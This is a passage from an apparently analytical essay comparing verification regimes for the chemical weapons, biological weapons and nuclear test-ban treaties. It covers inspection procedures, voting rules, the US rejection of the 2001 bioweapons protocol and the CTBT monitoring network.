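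Two to four inspectors fly to Britain, or up to six if they plan to take samples. The British government has already accepted each of them by name. At the airport, officials check the team's written mandate and compare its equipment with an approved list. Two civil servants and an adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down then escort the inspectors to the plant, which they must reach within 12 hours.

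The company first briefs the inspectors for up to three hours. They need this briefing because the company's declaration does not describe its manufacturing processes. Then they tour the plant and agree on a plan with the managers. They usually ask to see production lines, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment. They also ask to see the fire station and first aid room, because unusual antidotes or protective equipment could be a sign of work with something much more poisonous than the company has declared.

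Much of the work is accounting. The inspectors compare the thiodiglycol that the plant bought or imported over the past three years with what it used, sold, lost and threw away. If several tonnes are missing, someone may have diverted them. To make this comparison, the team reads stock records, invoices and delivery notes, which would probably also be useful to a competitor.

Inspections occasionally include sampling. Plant staff take the sample while inspectors watch, and the analysis normally happens on site. Samples may go to an outside laboratory if there is no alternative and the British authorities agree. One of the three British inspections in the fourth category in 2025 included sampling.

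Under managed access, the company may cover equipment, remove unrelated papers, or let inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet at random instead of opening all of them. British officials advise companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine use arouses suspicion and leads to more questions.

The inspectors draft a report within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, and the company and its government check it for errors and business secrets. Officials then make sure that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are taking nothing away without the company's consent. The final report usually follows in about two weeks. Inside the OPCW, only staff who need commercially sensitive information may see it, and in Britain it is a crime to disclose it without authorisation.

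Inspectors grade any discrepancies in their report. Small errors, such as a wrong address, are common, and the company corrects them in its next declaration. A plant that somebody forgot to declare would count as an "issue requiring further attention". The most serious grade, an "uncertainty", means that inspectors could not account for the chemicals or could not get enough access to rule out a Schedule 1 chemical. Uncertainties are very rare, and in Britain a company could face prosecution for causing one.

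These rules protect trade secrets fairly well, because the inspectors report to an agency, not to a competitor or a rival army, and take little away from the site. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, routine inspections make cheating somewhat easier to detect while giving a rival very little it could use in a conflict. They are less good at catching a determined cheat, because inspectors go to sites that a government has declared, and a government making nerve agent would presumably make it elsewhere.

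### Challenge inspections

The treaty uses challenge inspections to check undeclared sites. Any member may request one at any facility or location in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The request goes to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The treaty reserves sixteen of the Council's seats, as a rule, for the countries with the most important chemical industries in their regions.

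The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if at least 31 members, three-quarters of the total, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The state requesting the inspection and the state to be inspected do not vote. This is a strong version of the red light rule, since any eleven members can let an inspection proceed by not voting to stop it.

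The timetable below is for a challenge inspection of a site the host country has not declared. It follows *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Times are measured from the inspection team's arrival in the country.

| Latest time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
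| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the perimeter in the request or proposes another that encloses it |
| 36 hours | The team reaches the perimeter, starts watching the exits and may take air, soil and waste-water samples outside it |
| 108 hours | The host lets the team inside |

The inspection then lasts up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may be on the team. The accusing state may send an observer. The host can turn the observer away, but the final report, which goes to every member of the treaty, will mention the refusal.

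Although these inspections require only 12 hours' notice, up to 120 hours can pass between the host learning of the site and inspectors entering it, the same warning that an ordinary bulk chemical plant gets. Monitoring the exits makes this delay harder to exploit, but people and private cars may leave without inspection, so a government could probably remove documents and small equipment. Removing chemical traces from a building in five days would be harder.

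Inspectors and the host state negotiate the extent of access inside the site. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" but may protect national security and take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property. It can also limit chemical analysis to testing for listed chemicals and their breakdown products. This stops a sample from revealing an unrelated secret, but the test would miss a weapon that is not yet on the lists. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2020, two years after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England.

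### Why no state has requested one

In the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the Director-General reported that no member had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use, the treaty's other formal procedure, since the treaty entered into force.

SIPRI lists Syria and Russia as the main compliance concerns. In the past decade, members have asked the OPCW for missions outside the formal procedures over the use or threatened use of chemical weapons in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Britain, Germany and Ukraine. The Director-General says that the formal procedures came from a different political era and that members prefer these more flexible missions.

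That is partly reasonable, but many of these missions serve a different purpose. If someone uses a nerve agent in an English city, Britain can invite inspectors to identify it without the suspect's permission, and those inspectors never enter the suspect's laboratories. Only a challenge inspection gives the OPCW the right to enter an undeclared site against the will of the government that controls it.

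The rules give a state some reasons to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection. The request must include the information behind the suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. If the Executive Council finds that the request was abusive, it can consider making the requesting state pay for the inspection. If inspectors find nothing after a five-day delay, a guilty government can cite their report in its defense. A state that requests an inspection may also face a request in return. These concerns are untested, so it is hard to say which matters most.

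By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had also not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, though the treaty requires it. Twenty had given no usable information on visas, and 29 offered visas valid for only a year or less. A government could delay an inspection by withholding a visa.

Some lawyers want states to use challenge inspections. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues for one after the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, which killed about 43 people. A request would at least have shown whether the procedure works when the accused government is hostile.

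### How American law narrows access

The United States ratified the treaty in April 1997. Eighteen months later, Congress passed a law governing inspections on American soil, now part of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The law addresses many of the objections opponents raised during the ratification debate.

An American plant owner may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then get a warrant. For a routine inspection this is mostly a formality, since a judge must issue the warrant promptly once officials show that the site is on the right list and that the OPCW chose it properly. A challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A foreign government's suspicion might not meet that standard, especially if the evidence is secret. The treaty partly accommodates this problem by letting host states take account of their constitutions.

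The U.S. Code allows the President to deny any inspection that might threaten national security. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host country protect sensitive things during a challenge inspection, but it also obliges every member to permit the inspection. A President who used this power to refuse a valid request would, on a plain reading of the treaty, put the United States in breach.

Congress also barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the country. This changes little for ordinary commercial plants, because most analysis happens on site. But it could matter a great deal in a challenge inspection, because the OPCW relies on a network of approved laboratories for outside analysis, and other members might not trust a result that came only from laboratories in the accused country.

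Some of the other limits are mainly meant to reassure companies. Inspectors may not look at pricing, research or patent data unless the treaty requires it. Under the U.S. Code, an FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety regulators may not, presumably so that companies need not fear fines for something unrelated to weapons. This seems an easy way to win companies' support, since it does not hinder the inspectors.

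The exemptions on refusal and samples do more harm. They weaken the treaty mostly at the sites where a serious violation would be hidden, and any government that receives an American request can cite them in response. Britain, by contrast, tells companies in its guide that member states cannot refuse an inspection or sampling, and a plant that withholds access may face prosecution.

### Trade restrictions and the growth of membership

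Since April 2000, three years after the treaty entered into force, members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Before that, they could if the buyer's government certified that the use was peaceful. Sales of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members still require only such a certificate. Members also promise not to maintain restrictions among themselves that would hamper peaceful trade in chemicals.

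The penalty for staying out grows with membership, because an outsider to a treaty with thirty members can still trade with everyone else, while an outsider to one with 193 has almost nobody left to trade with. In Gilligan's model, a state that refuses to join blocks the treaty for everyone, whereas here the treaty goes ahead and the state that refused loses trade.

The separate effects of the trade penalty and the mild routine inspections on membership are hard to measure, because the treaty contained both. The penalty gave American producers an argument that senators could understand, and it probably helped persuade other exporting countries to join. But the American producers' top priorities in the negotiations had also included protecting trade secrets and keeping the burden of inspections reasonable. They probably would not have accepted unlimited access to save about 1 per cent of their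 exports.

Neither explanation applies much to many of the 193 members. A country with no large chemical plants has little Schedule 2 trade to lose and nothing for routine inspectors to visit. Membership also gives it the right to receive help if someone attacks it with chemical weapons.

The trade penalty has been least effective against governments with military reasons to stay out. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have been subject to it for more than 25 years without joining. Syria was subject to it for thirteen years before joining in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. This suggests that trade restrictions can offset commercial objections to joining but not strategic ones.

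### Whether the treaty escaped the tradeoff

The Chemical Weapons Convention is good evidence that a treaty can combine intrusive verification with wide membership, even when commercial secrets are at stake. Inspectors read company invoices and walk through working factories, with help from the companies' own governments. Britain reports that its 2025 inspections ended without incident or unresolved issues. Nothing comparable exists for biological weapons, where talks on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001. The trade-off for the chemical treaty's success was a low rate of inspection, particularly in countries with thousands of plants.

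The evidence on military secrets is much weaker. The treaty's 193 members have formally agreed to let inspectors into any building in their territory at another member's request. But each time members have suspected one another of serious violations since 1997, they have chosen other procedures. Defenders of the treaty can argue that the right deters cheating even if no one uses it, but it deters only if governments expect someone to invoke it, and that expectation must be weaker now than in 1997.

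It seems more likely that many governments accepted challenge inspections because they expected them to be rare and had ways to limit them. If so, the tradeoff between intrusiveness and participation remains, and members have so far avoided it by never using the treaty's most intrusive provision. A challenge inspection at a secret military site would test this by showing how many members stayed in the treaty afterward.

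## The biological weapons treaty that stayed without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. Governments signed it in 1972, and it entered into force in 1975. By 2025 it had 189 members, four fewer than the later Chemical Weapons Convention. Leaving out inspections has not brought it more members than the chemical treaty, though the chemical treaty also had trade penalties that encouraged states to join. North Korea, which has never joined the chemical treaty, has belonged to the biological one since 1987, and the United States accuses it of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme.

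A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Since 1987 members have also exchanged reports on their biological activities. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, describe these reports as patchy. The three British academics were among the most persistent advocates of adding inspections.

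### What the Soviet programme showed

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that formally look after a treaty, while it was expanding a secret germ weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had done offensive work there, yet Russian diplomats later repeated the meat story in negotiations, according to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004).

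American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but the convention gave outsiders no right to examine the victims or the site. When foreign scientists investigated in 1992, they found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. A right to investigate outbreaks might have allowed them to identify the source more than a decade earlier.

Routine inspections might not have exposed the rest of the programme. Western governments learned its scale mainly from a defector in 1989, and Soviet officials could have shown inspectors only the harmless laboratories. The Soviet Union would probably also have refused to sign a treaty with strong inspections in 1972. The other members gained a Soviet signature by leaving inspections out, but they had little means of checking whether the Soviet Union complied.

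### The draft protocol

At a review conference in 1991, the United States blocked talks on verification because it thought no international body could verify the ban. It agreed only to an expert study. In 1992 and 1993 the experts, known as VEREX, assessed 21 possible measures and concluded that none would be enough alone but that some could help in combination. Ward calls the results vague and inconclusive. The Clinton administration also doubted that anyone could verify compliance, but it thought more openness could deter some violations. In 1994 the convention's members set up the Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated from 1995 to 2001 over a protocol, a separate treaty that each member could join or decline.

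Some of the negotiating governments were under suspicion. Russia proposed that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, could authorise an investigation, and later proposed excluding evidence from defectors. It also wanted the protocol to list permitted quantities of germs, which Ward believes would have given legal cover to weapons work.

In 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a 218-page compromise text. The table compares its main measures with the convention alone. The ratings are Pearson and colleagues' own judgments.

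| Measure in the draft | Under the convention alone | Rated value as a deterrent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory declarations of the most relevant facilities | Patchy reports | Moderate |
| Visits to declared facilities chosen at random | None | Good |
| Questions about a declaration, followed if necessary by a visit | None | Good |
| Investigation of a suspect facility | None | High |
| Field investigation, for example of suspected use | A UN investigation, if the state concerned invites it | High |

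The random visits would have been rare. Pearson and colleagues assumed that states would declare about 2,500 facilities worldwide, with a typical European country declaring tens of them. They estimated that inspectors would visit about 90 facilities a year, or 3.6 per cent, so an average facility would receive one visit every 28 years.

### Why the United States rejected the draft

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. More than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had just endorsed it as the basis for a final agreement. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) raised concerns about commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, but its most far-reaching objection was that inspections would not work.

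Mahley said that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not yield useful, accurate or complete information. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of potentially relevant facilities. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that enough access makes cheating detectable, and American officials were in effect denying that this is true for biology.

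Two weeks earlier, Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, had explained the difficulty at a House Committee on Government Reform hearing, published as *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002). An army needs many tons of a chemical agent but only pounds of a biological one, and the equipment to make the biological agent fits inside an ordinary building. Almost all of this work is legal if its purpose is peaceful, so an inspector has to judge intent.

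Counting materials is much less useful in a biological facility than in a chemical plant. Brown (2021), in *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, notes that nuclear and chemical inspectors both rely on it. But a single *E. coli* bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and, by his figures, can copy itself every 15 minutes. With unlimited nutrients, one cell could become a gram of bacteria in about ten hours. A biological facility could therefore account for every gram on the day of a visit and have a new stock by the next morning.

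Iraq is probably the best test of the American claim, because UN inspectors there had far wider powers than any treaty would give them. They started work in 1991, but Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons agents until 1995, after the inspectors had traced imports of much more growth medium than its hospitals could use. So Mahley was right that inspections give an incomplete picture, but he went too far in suggesting they reveal nothing useful.

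Biodefence, or research on protection against germ weapons, raised a different problem. The United States had the largest declared programme, and Mahley argued that declaring all of it would expose sensitive information, while exempting parts would let other states hide weapons work under the same exemptions. Pearson and colleagues reply that American negotiators had themselves asked for the exemptions and that other states with biodefence programmes accepted the text, so Pearson and colleagues could not see which provisions worried Washington. Six weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ plant from commercial equipment. Officials described both projects as defensive, but an inspector would have had trouble telling them from violations.

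The dispute over export controls had little to do with inspectors. The convention forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, but also promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted the protocol to abolish the Australia Group, an informal club through which Western governments coordinate their export licences. Under the four countries' proposal, a buyer's assurance of peaceful use would normally be enough to obtain a licence, and a panel of experts could overrule a refusal. Ward points out that a government defending a refusal before the panel would have had to reveal its intelligence sources.

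Ward argues that these demands would have made the talks fail even without the American rejection. The broad support for Tóth's text counts against this, but endorsing a text as a basis for agreement is easier than accepting it. Mahley also quoted a demand from that same week that export control regimes "be dissolved". Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, blames both these kinds of political disputes and a technology that made them harder to resolve. That fits the record better than the explanation that states simply refused intrusive inspections, since the draft's visits were fairly mild and the United States thought that stricter ones would fail too.

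### Drug companies and chemical companies

American drug and biotechnology companies objected to the protocol, but not to all inspections. Arms control scientists and representatives of PhRMA, the main drug industry group, jointly wrote *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000). Both groups supported yearly declarations, managed access and challenge investigations of suspected violations. They disagreed about visits to companies that nobody had accused. The scientists considered these visits essential, while the industry representatives thought their value did not justify the risk to trade secrets and reputations.

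Companies accepted challenge investigations, the most intrusive measure, but refused milder ones such as random visits. A challenge investigation would have required evidence of a violation and a vote by the protocol's governing council, so an innocent company could expect never to face one, whereas most random visits would have been to innocent companies. Chemical producers, by contrast, accepted routine inspections and helped to write the rules for them.

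One proposed explanation is that drug companies had more valuable secrets. According to an American law of 1999, a single bacterial strain could represent a large proportion of a company's investment, and losing it during an inspection could cost billions. Mahley added that even a plant's capacity could reveal the size of its expected market. These fears are plausible, but there is little evidence that visits would have justified them. Brown describes an American trial visit to a government-owned facility in which the visitors picked up only limited proprietary information. Opponents of the chemical treaty had made similar predictions, which Pearson and colleagues say had not come true.

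The trial better supports another of Mahley's complaints, that protecting secrets could make an innocent company look guilty. The visitors became more suspicious of the areas they could not enter, even though their hosts offered other ways to answer their questions. The trial team also concluded that it was almost impossible to show that a facility was not doing weapons work.

The best-supported difference between the industries is therefore how much an inspection could prove. A chemical company can show where its thiodiglycol went by opening its books. Opening laboratories to inspectors carries a similar commercial risk for a drug company, but does much less to clear it of suspicion. Incentives probably mattered too, since chemical producers had exports to protect and there is little sign that drug companies feared a similar loss.

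Drug companies might have become more willing with time. The American think tank CSIS later recruited more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections, hoping they would contribute as chemical producers had.

### Whether a modest protocol would have deterred cheating

Supporters thought the United States should have compared the draft with having no verification, instead of with perfect verification. Compulsory declarations would have given governments something to check their intelligence against. If a satellite or a defector pointed to an undeclared laboratory, other members could ask about it and then request an investigation. A government that wanted to use a declared vaccine plant for weapons could never have been sure inspectors would stay away, so it would have had to build a secret site at greater cost and risk.

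John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, argued in November 2001 that violators would not declare their weapons sites. He said the protocol would then give them a "safe harbor", because they could point to their good standing as members. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002) reply in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that violators would probably not join, because membership would make exposure more likely.

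If they are right, the protocol would have lost the states that most needed inspecting. Their absence might have been informative, but only if innocent states joined, and the United States also planned to stay out for its own reasons. Random visits also look weaker than the "good" rating implies. A declared plant with a 3.6 per cent chance of a visit each year would have had about a 31 per cent chance of at least one visit in ten years, and the visitors might have noticed nothing. The case for investigations is stronger, because they would have followed up specific evidence. After Sverdlovsk, even a slow and disputed investigation would have been better than having no right to ask for one.

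### The working group in 2026

Verification returned to the formal agenda in 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group works by consensus, so any member can block its report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that by late August negotiators had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft text, formally or informally. The agreed text is provisional until they adopt the whole report.

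The draft would create one body to review scientific developments and another to help members obtain peaceful technology and assistance. For verification, it would create only another working group, open to all members. Negotiators had settled almost all of the topics the group would discuss, including prohibited activities, quantities of agents, and equipment, but they had not agreed on any inspections. Russia and Iran had objected to parts of the draft at earlier sessions, and in August the United States raised questions about references to legally binding measures.

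Export controls, which had divided the Ad Hoc Group 25 years earlier, were still among the hardest subjects. Members also disagreed about funding and about whether the new bodies should need consensus to act. The working group had still not adopted a report when its last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI boosting biological weapons threat* (2026). Even if the group adopts a report, a review conference in 2027 will have to approve its recommendations before the new talks on verification can begin.

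## The nuclear test ban's remote sensors and its on-site inspections

A nuclear explosion is harder to hide than a batch of bacteria, because instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect it. By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could already detect most tests in the air, under water and in space without entering each other's territory. Underground tests were harder to identify because seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes, so somebody had to visit the site to be certain.

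Early in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, as Daley recounts in his article on arms control lessons for AI. Each number reflected a government's judgment of how much doubt it could accept, rather than a seismologist's calculation. Inspections also created opportunities for espionage. The two sides had not settled how inspections would work, so an offer of five might not have saved the talks.

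In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty has more than a hundred members and no inspectors. Members could still test underground, and most of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear tests took place after 1963.

Scientists kept working on the underground problem. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from both sides of the Cold War to study how countries could pool their earthquake records. The group ran large trial exchanges of data in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Daley credits it with two decades of developing and testing ideas that later went into a full test ban.

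The UN General Assembly adopted that full ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in September 1996. By July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna agency preparing to verify compliance. The treaty's remote sensors already operate, but its inspectors have no right to conduct on-site inspections because the treaty is still not in force.

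### How the sensors find an explosion

The treaty's International Monitoring System will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete. By February 2026 the agency had certified 307 of the 337 facilities. The U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* reproduces the rules for the four kinds of station.

| Technology | Stations | What it picks up |
| --- | --- | --- |
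| Seismic | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary | Shock waves through the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80, of which 40 also measure certain gases | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |

If a government sets off a nuclear device in a tunnel, the seismic waves reach the nearest station first and more distant ones later. Primary stations send their readings continuously to the data centre in Vienna, which can request more from auxiliary stations. Computers there calculate the place and time that best fit all the arrival times, and analysts check the result. The location is more precise when stations surround the event.

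The centre then screens out events that look natural. Many earthquakes are too deep to be tests, since nobody can dig a shaft 50 kilometres down. The shape of the signal helps identify the rest. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, whereas an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault and usually sends stronger waves along the surface for its size.

Seismic waves can show that an explosion occurred, but not that it was nuclear. The network needs radioactive particles or gases to establish that, and these may take weeks to seep out and drift to a station, if they escape at all.

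Every signatory can receive both the raw readings and the analysis, and first estimates of the location, size and depth of a suspected test arrive within hours. Under the treaty's protocol (CTBTO, 2023), the centre reports how well an event fits the screening criteria and leaves governments to judge whether it was a nuclear test.

The network can currently identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. A tester could try to stay below that limit by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. In 1966 the United States did this in a salt cavity in Mississippi and weakened the signal about seventyfold.

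Daley notes that opponents of a test ban assumed such an evasion would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep the radioactive gas in. A US National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2002 that a country could not count on hiding a test of more than one or two kilotons this way. In September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked the experiment to suspicions about China.

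### The North Korean tests

North Korea is the only country known to have tested nuclear weapons this century, and the network detected all six of its declared tests. The magnitudes below are the CTBTO's. The yields are the ranges outside experts most often give, since North Korea has not published reliable figures.

| Date | Seismic magnitude | Estimated yield in kilotons | Radioactive evidence at the network's stations |
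| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | Under 1 | Yes, in Canada about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 2 to 5 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 6 to 16 | Yes, in Japan about eight weeks later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 7 to 15 | Nothing conclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 10 to 25 | Nothing conclusive |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 100 to 250 | Nothing conclusive |

The 2006 result is the most impressive, because the explosion was small and the network was far from complete. But North Korea's six tests were fairly easy cases. It announced every one, so nobody had to argue about whether a signal was an earthquake, and all six were probably above the 500-tonne limit. India was a harder case. It said it had set off two devices of less than a kiloton on 13 May 1998, and seismologists found no sign of them, though the treaty's network had barely been started.

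The missing radioactive evidence matters less for large explosions than for small ones. Nobody would use 10,000 tonnes of chemical explosive in a North Korean mountain to fake a nuclear test, but a signal from a blast of a few hundred tonnes could come from a mine or quarry. The treaty therefore asks members to voluntarily report chemical blasts of 300 tonnes or more.

North Korea has never signed the treaty, which keeps inspectors out, but stations in other countries can still detect shock waves from its tests. Remote monitoring therefore requires enough countries around a suspected state to host stations, though the suspected state itself does not have to take part.

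### How an inspection would work

The treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2019), would let any member request an inspection on another member's territory or in an area that no state controls, such as the high seas. The request would have to rest on data from the monitoring system, technical information from the requesting member's own satellites and sensors, or both. Defector testimony, which exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme, would not be enough by itself.

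The accused state would hear of the request within six hours and then have 72 hours to explain the event. The 51-member Executive Council would vote within 96 hours of the request, and at least 30 members would have to approve the inspection. Under this "green light" rule, any 22 members could block an inspection by withholding their votes. A challenge inspection under the chemical treaty goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

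Thirty votes could be hard to get. North America and Western Europe together have ten of the seats, and Eastern Europe, a group that includes Russia, has seven. Even if every member of both groups supported an American request to inspect a Chinese site, the request would need at least thirteen more votes from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

An approved team would reach the country within six days of the request and start work within 72 hours of landing. It could search a single area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, about two-thirds the size of Greater London, and no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. The team could have up to 40 members, or more during drilling, and none could come from the accusing or the accused state. They would start with the less intrusive techniques.

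| Stage | What the council must do | What inspectors may use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 25 days after approval | 30 of 51 members approve the inspection | Photography, radiation measurements, samples of soil, water and air, and sensors that listen for aftershocks |
| Up to day 60 | Nothing, unless 26 members vote to stop | Also radar, magnetic and gravity surveys, and artificial shocks that reveal cavities |
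| Drilling, if the team proposes it | 26 members approve | Boreholes to reach radioactive material |
| Up to 70 more days | 26 members approve | The techniques listed in the request for more time |

The early stages have to move quickly because the evidence fades. Aftershocks die away within weeks. Xenon-133, a gas that nuclear explosions produce, loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so less than a thousandth remains after 60 days. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock, lasts longer, with a half-life of 35 days.

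The host would have considerable protection. It could cover equipment, limit radiation detectors to signals relevant to a test, and hold back photographs of unrelated sensitive sites. It could also declare up to 50 square kilometres of restricted sites, which is 5 per cent of the largest possible search area. Inspectors could enter these sites only after showing that they could not complete their work from outside. The host would have the final say on access, but it would have to offer other ways to answer the inspectors' questions and could not use these rights to conceal a violation.

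A state that abused the procedure could have to pay for the preparations and temporarily lose its right to request inspections or sit on the council. These penalties protect potential hosts from harassment, but they may also discourage requests from governments with honest suspicions but little evidence.

On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. The council that would vote on them does not yet exist, and no state has a legal duty to admit a team. The sensors could start earlier because the agency arranges each station with the country that hosts it. The agency can only rehearse inspections. Its head, Robert Floyd, explained in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising in Namibia in November 2026, with some playing the inspectors and others the accused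 and accusing governments. The last big preparatory exercise took place in Hungary in 2024, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*.

### Sensors and inspectors compared

| | Monitoring system | On-site inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrusiveness | Low. The host owns and runs each station, and agency staff visit to check the equipment | High. Up to 40 foreigners, or more during drilling, could search one area for as long as 130 days |
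| Detection | Explosions of about 500 tonnes or more almost anywhere, but often without proof that they were nuclear | Could prove that an explosion was nuclear, but only in an area that other evidence has already picked out |
| Cost | Part of an agency budget of about $130 million a year | Unknown, since none has taken place. The agency would repay the host's expenses |
| Acceptance | Stations operate in the United States, Russia and China, none of which is bound by a ratification | 179 states have agreed by ratifying, but no state yet has to admit anyone |

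In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state refuses monitoring that would help a rival in a conflict. The seismic network gives rivals little such help. A station in Russia records earthquakes and explosions but collects no information about the missiles at a nearby base. An inspection team poses a much greater risk because it would spend weeks in an area that a rival had chosen, quite possibly around a weapons laboratory or a test site. It makes sense that governments have let the agency install sensors but have not brought the inspections into effect.

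The two systems would work best together, with sensors locating a suspicious event and inspectors determining what happened. But the sensors may miss very small tests, which would leave inspectors without a site to search. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, including those the sensors may miss. When reports of secret low-yield tests circulated in 2019, senior advisers to the CTBTO (2019) replied that all signatories shared this "zero-yield" reading. A ban only on tests above one kiloton would have been closer to what the sensors can detect, but it would have let experienced nuclear powers keep learning from small explosions.

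### The 44 states that must ratify

The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 named states has ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and were recorded by the International Atomic Energy Agency as having nuclear power or research reactors. They include Bangladesh and Peru as well as the nuclear powers, because a country with a reactor has at least some of the knowledge needed to build a bomb.

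Thirty-five of the 44 states have ratified the treaty. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed it but have no ratification in force, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. These nine include every country with nuclear weapons except Britain and France.

The rule guarantees coverage, since the treaty cannot take effect while a country likely to test remains outside it. It also gives each of the 44 states a veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states, and once in force, its trade restrictions put pressure on the states outside. The test ban cannot build pressure this way. It resembles Gilligan's model, in which one refusal blocks the agreement for all, except that the reluctant states have seen no reason to give in.

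Members hold conferences every two years to encourage ratification, but these conferences cannot waive the rule. An amendment cannot remove it either, because the treaty can be amended only after it enters into force. The treaty has near-universal support and a working detection network, but thirty years after its adoption the rule still keeps it from entering into force.

### What the Senate rejected in 1999

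The US Senate voted on the treaty on 13 October 1999. It needed 67 votes in favour and got 48, with 51 against. Only four Republicans supported it.

Verification was one of the opponents' main arguments. The monitoring network was mostly unbuilt, American intelligence agencies doubted that they could reliably detect very small tests, and people still remembered India's claim from the previous year. Opponents also thought that requiring 30 of 51 votes made inspections too hard to approve. They mostly complained that verification would be too weak, whereas opponents in the chemical weapons debate two years earlier had warned that inspectors would see too much.

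Some senators also had an objection to the treaty that even perfect verification would not have resolved. The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and was relying on computer simulations and laboratory experiments to keep its warheads reliable. This programme was new, and the senators did not want to give up testing permanently before it had been shown to work.

Party politics also played a part. Republican leaders scheduled the vote less than two weeks ahead. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to postpone it, and President Clinton also asked for a postponement. The leaders would not agree without a promise that the treaty would stay off the agenda until after the next election.

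A senator who believed that small secret tests would help Russia or China, and that American warheads might someday need testing, had two reasons to think that a ban would hurt the United States more than its rivals. Better verification would have weakened only the first reason, and it would have had to change nineteen votes. The agency has certified over 300 facilities since 1999, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again. This suggests that weak verification was a real objection but probably not the decisive one.

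### Why other states have stayed out

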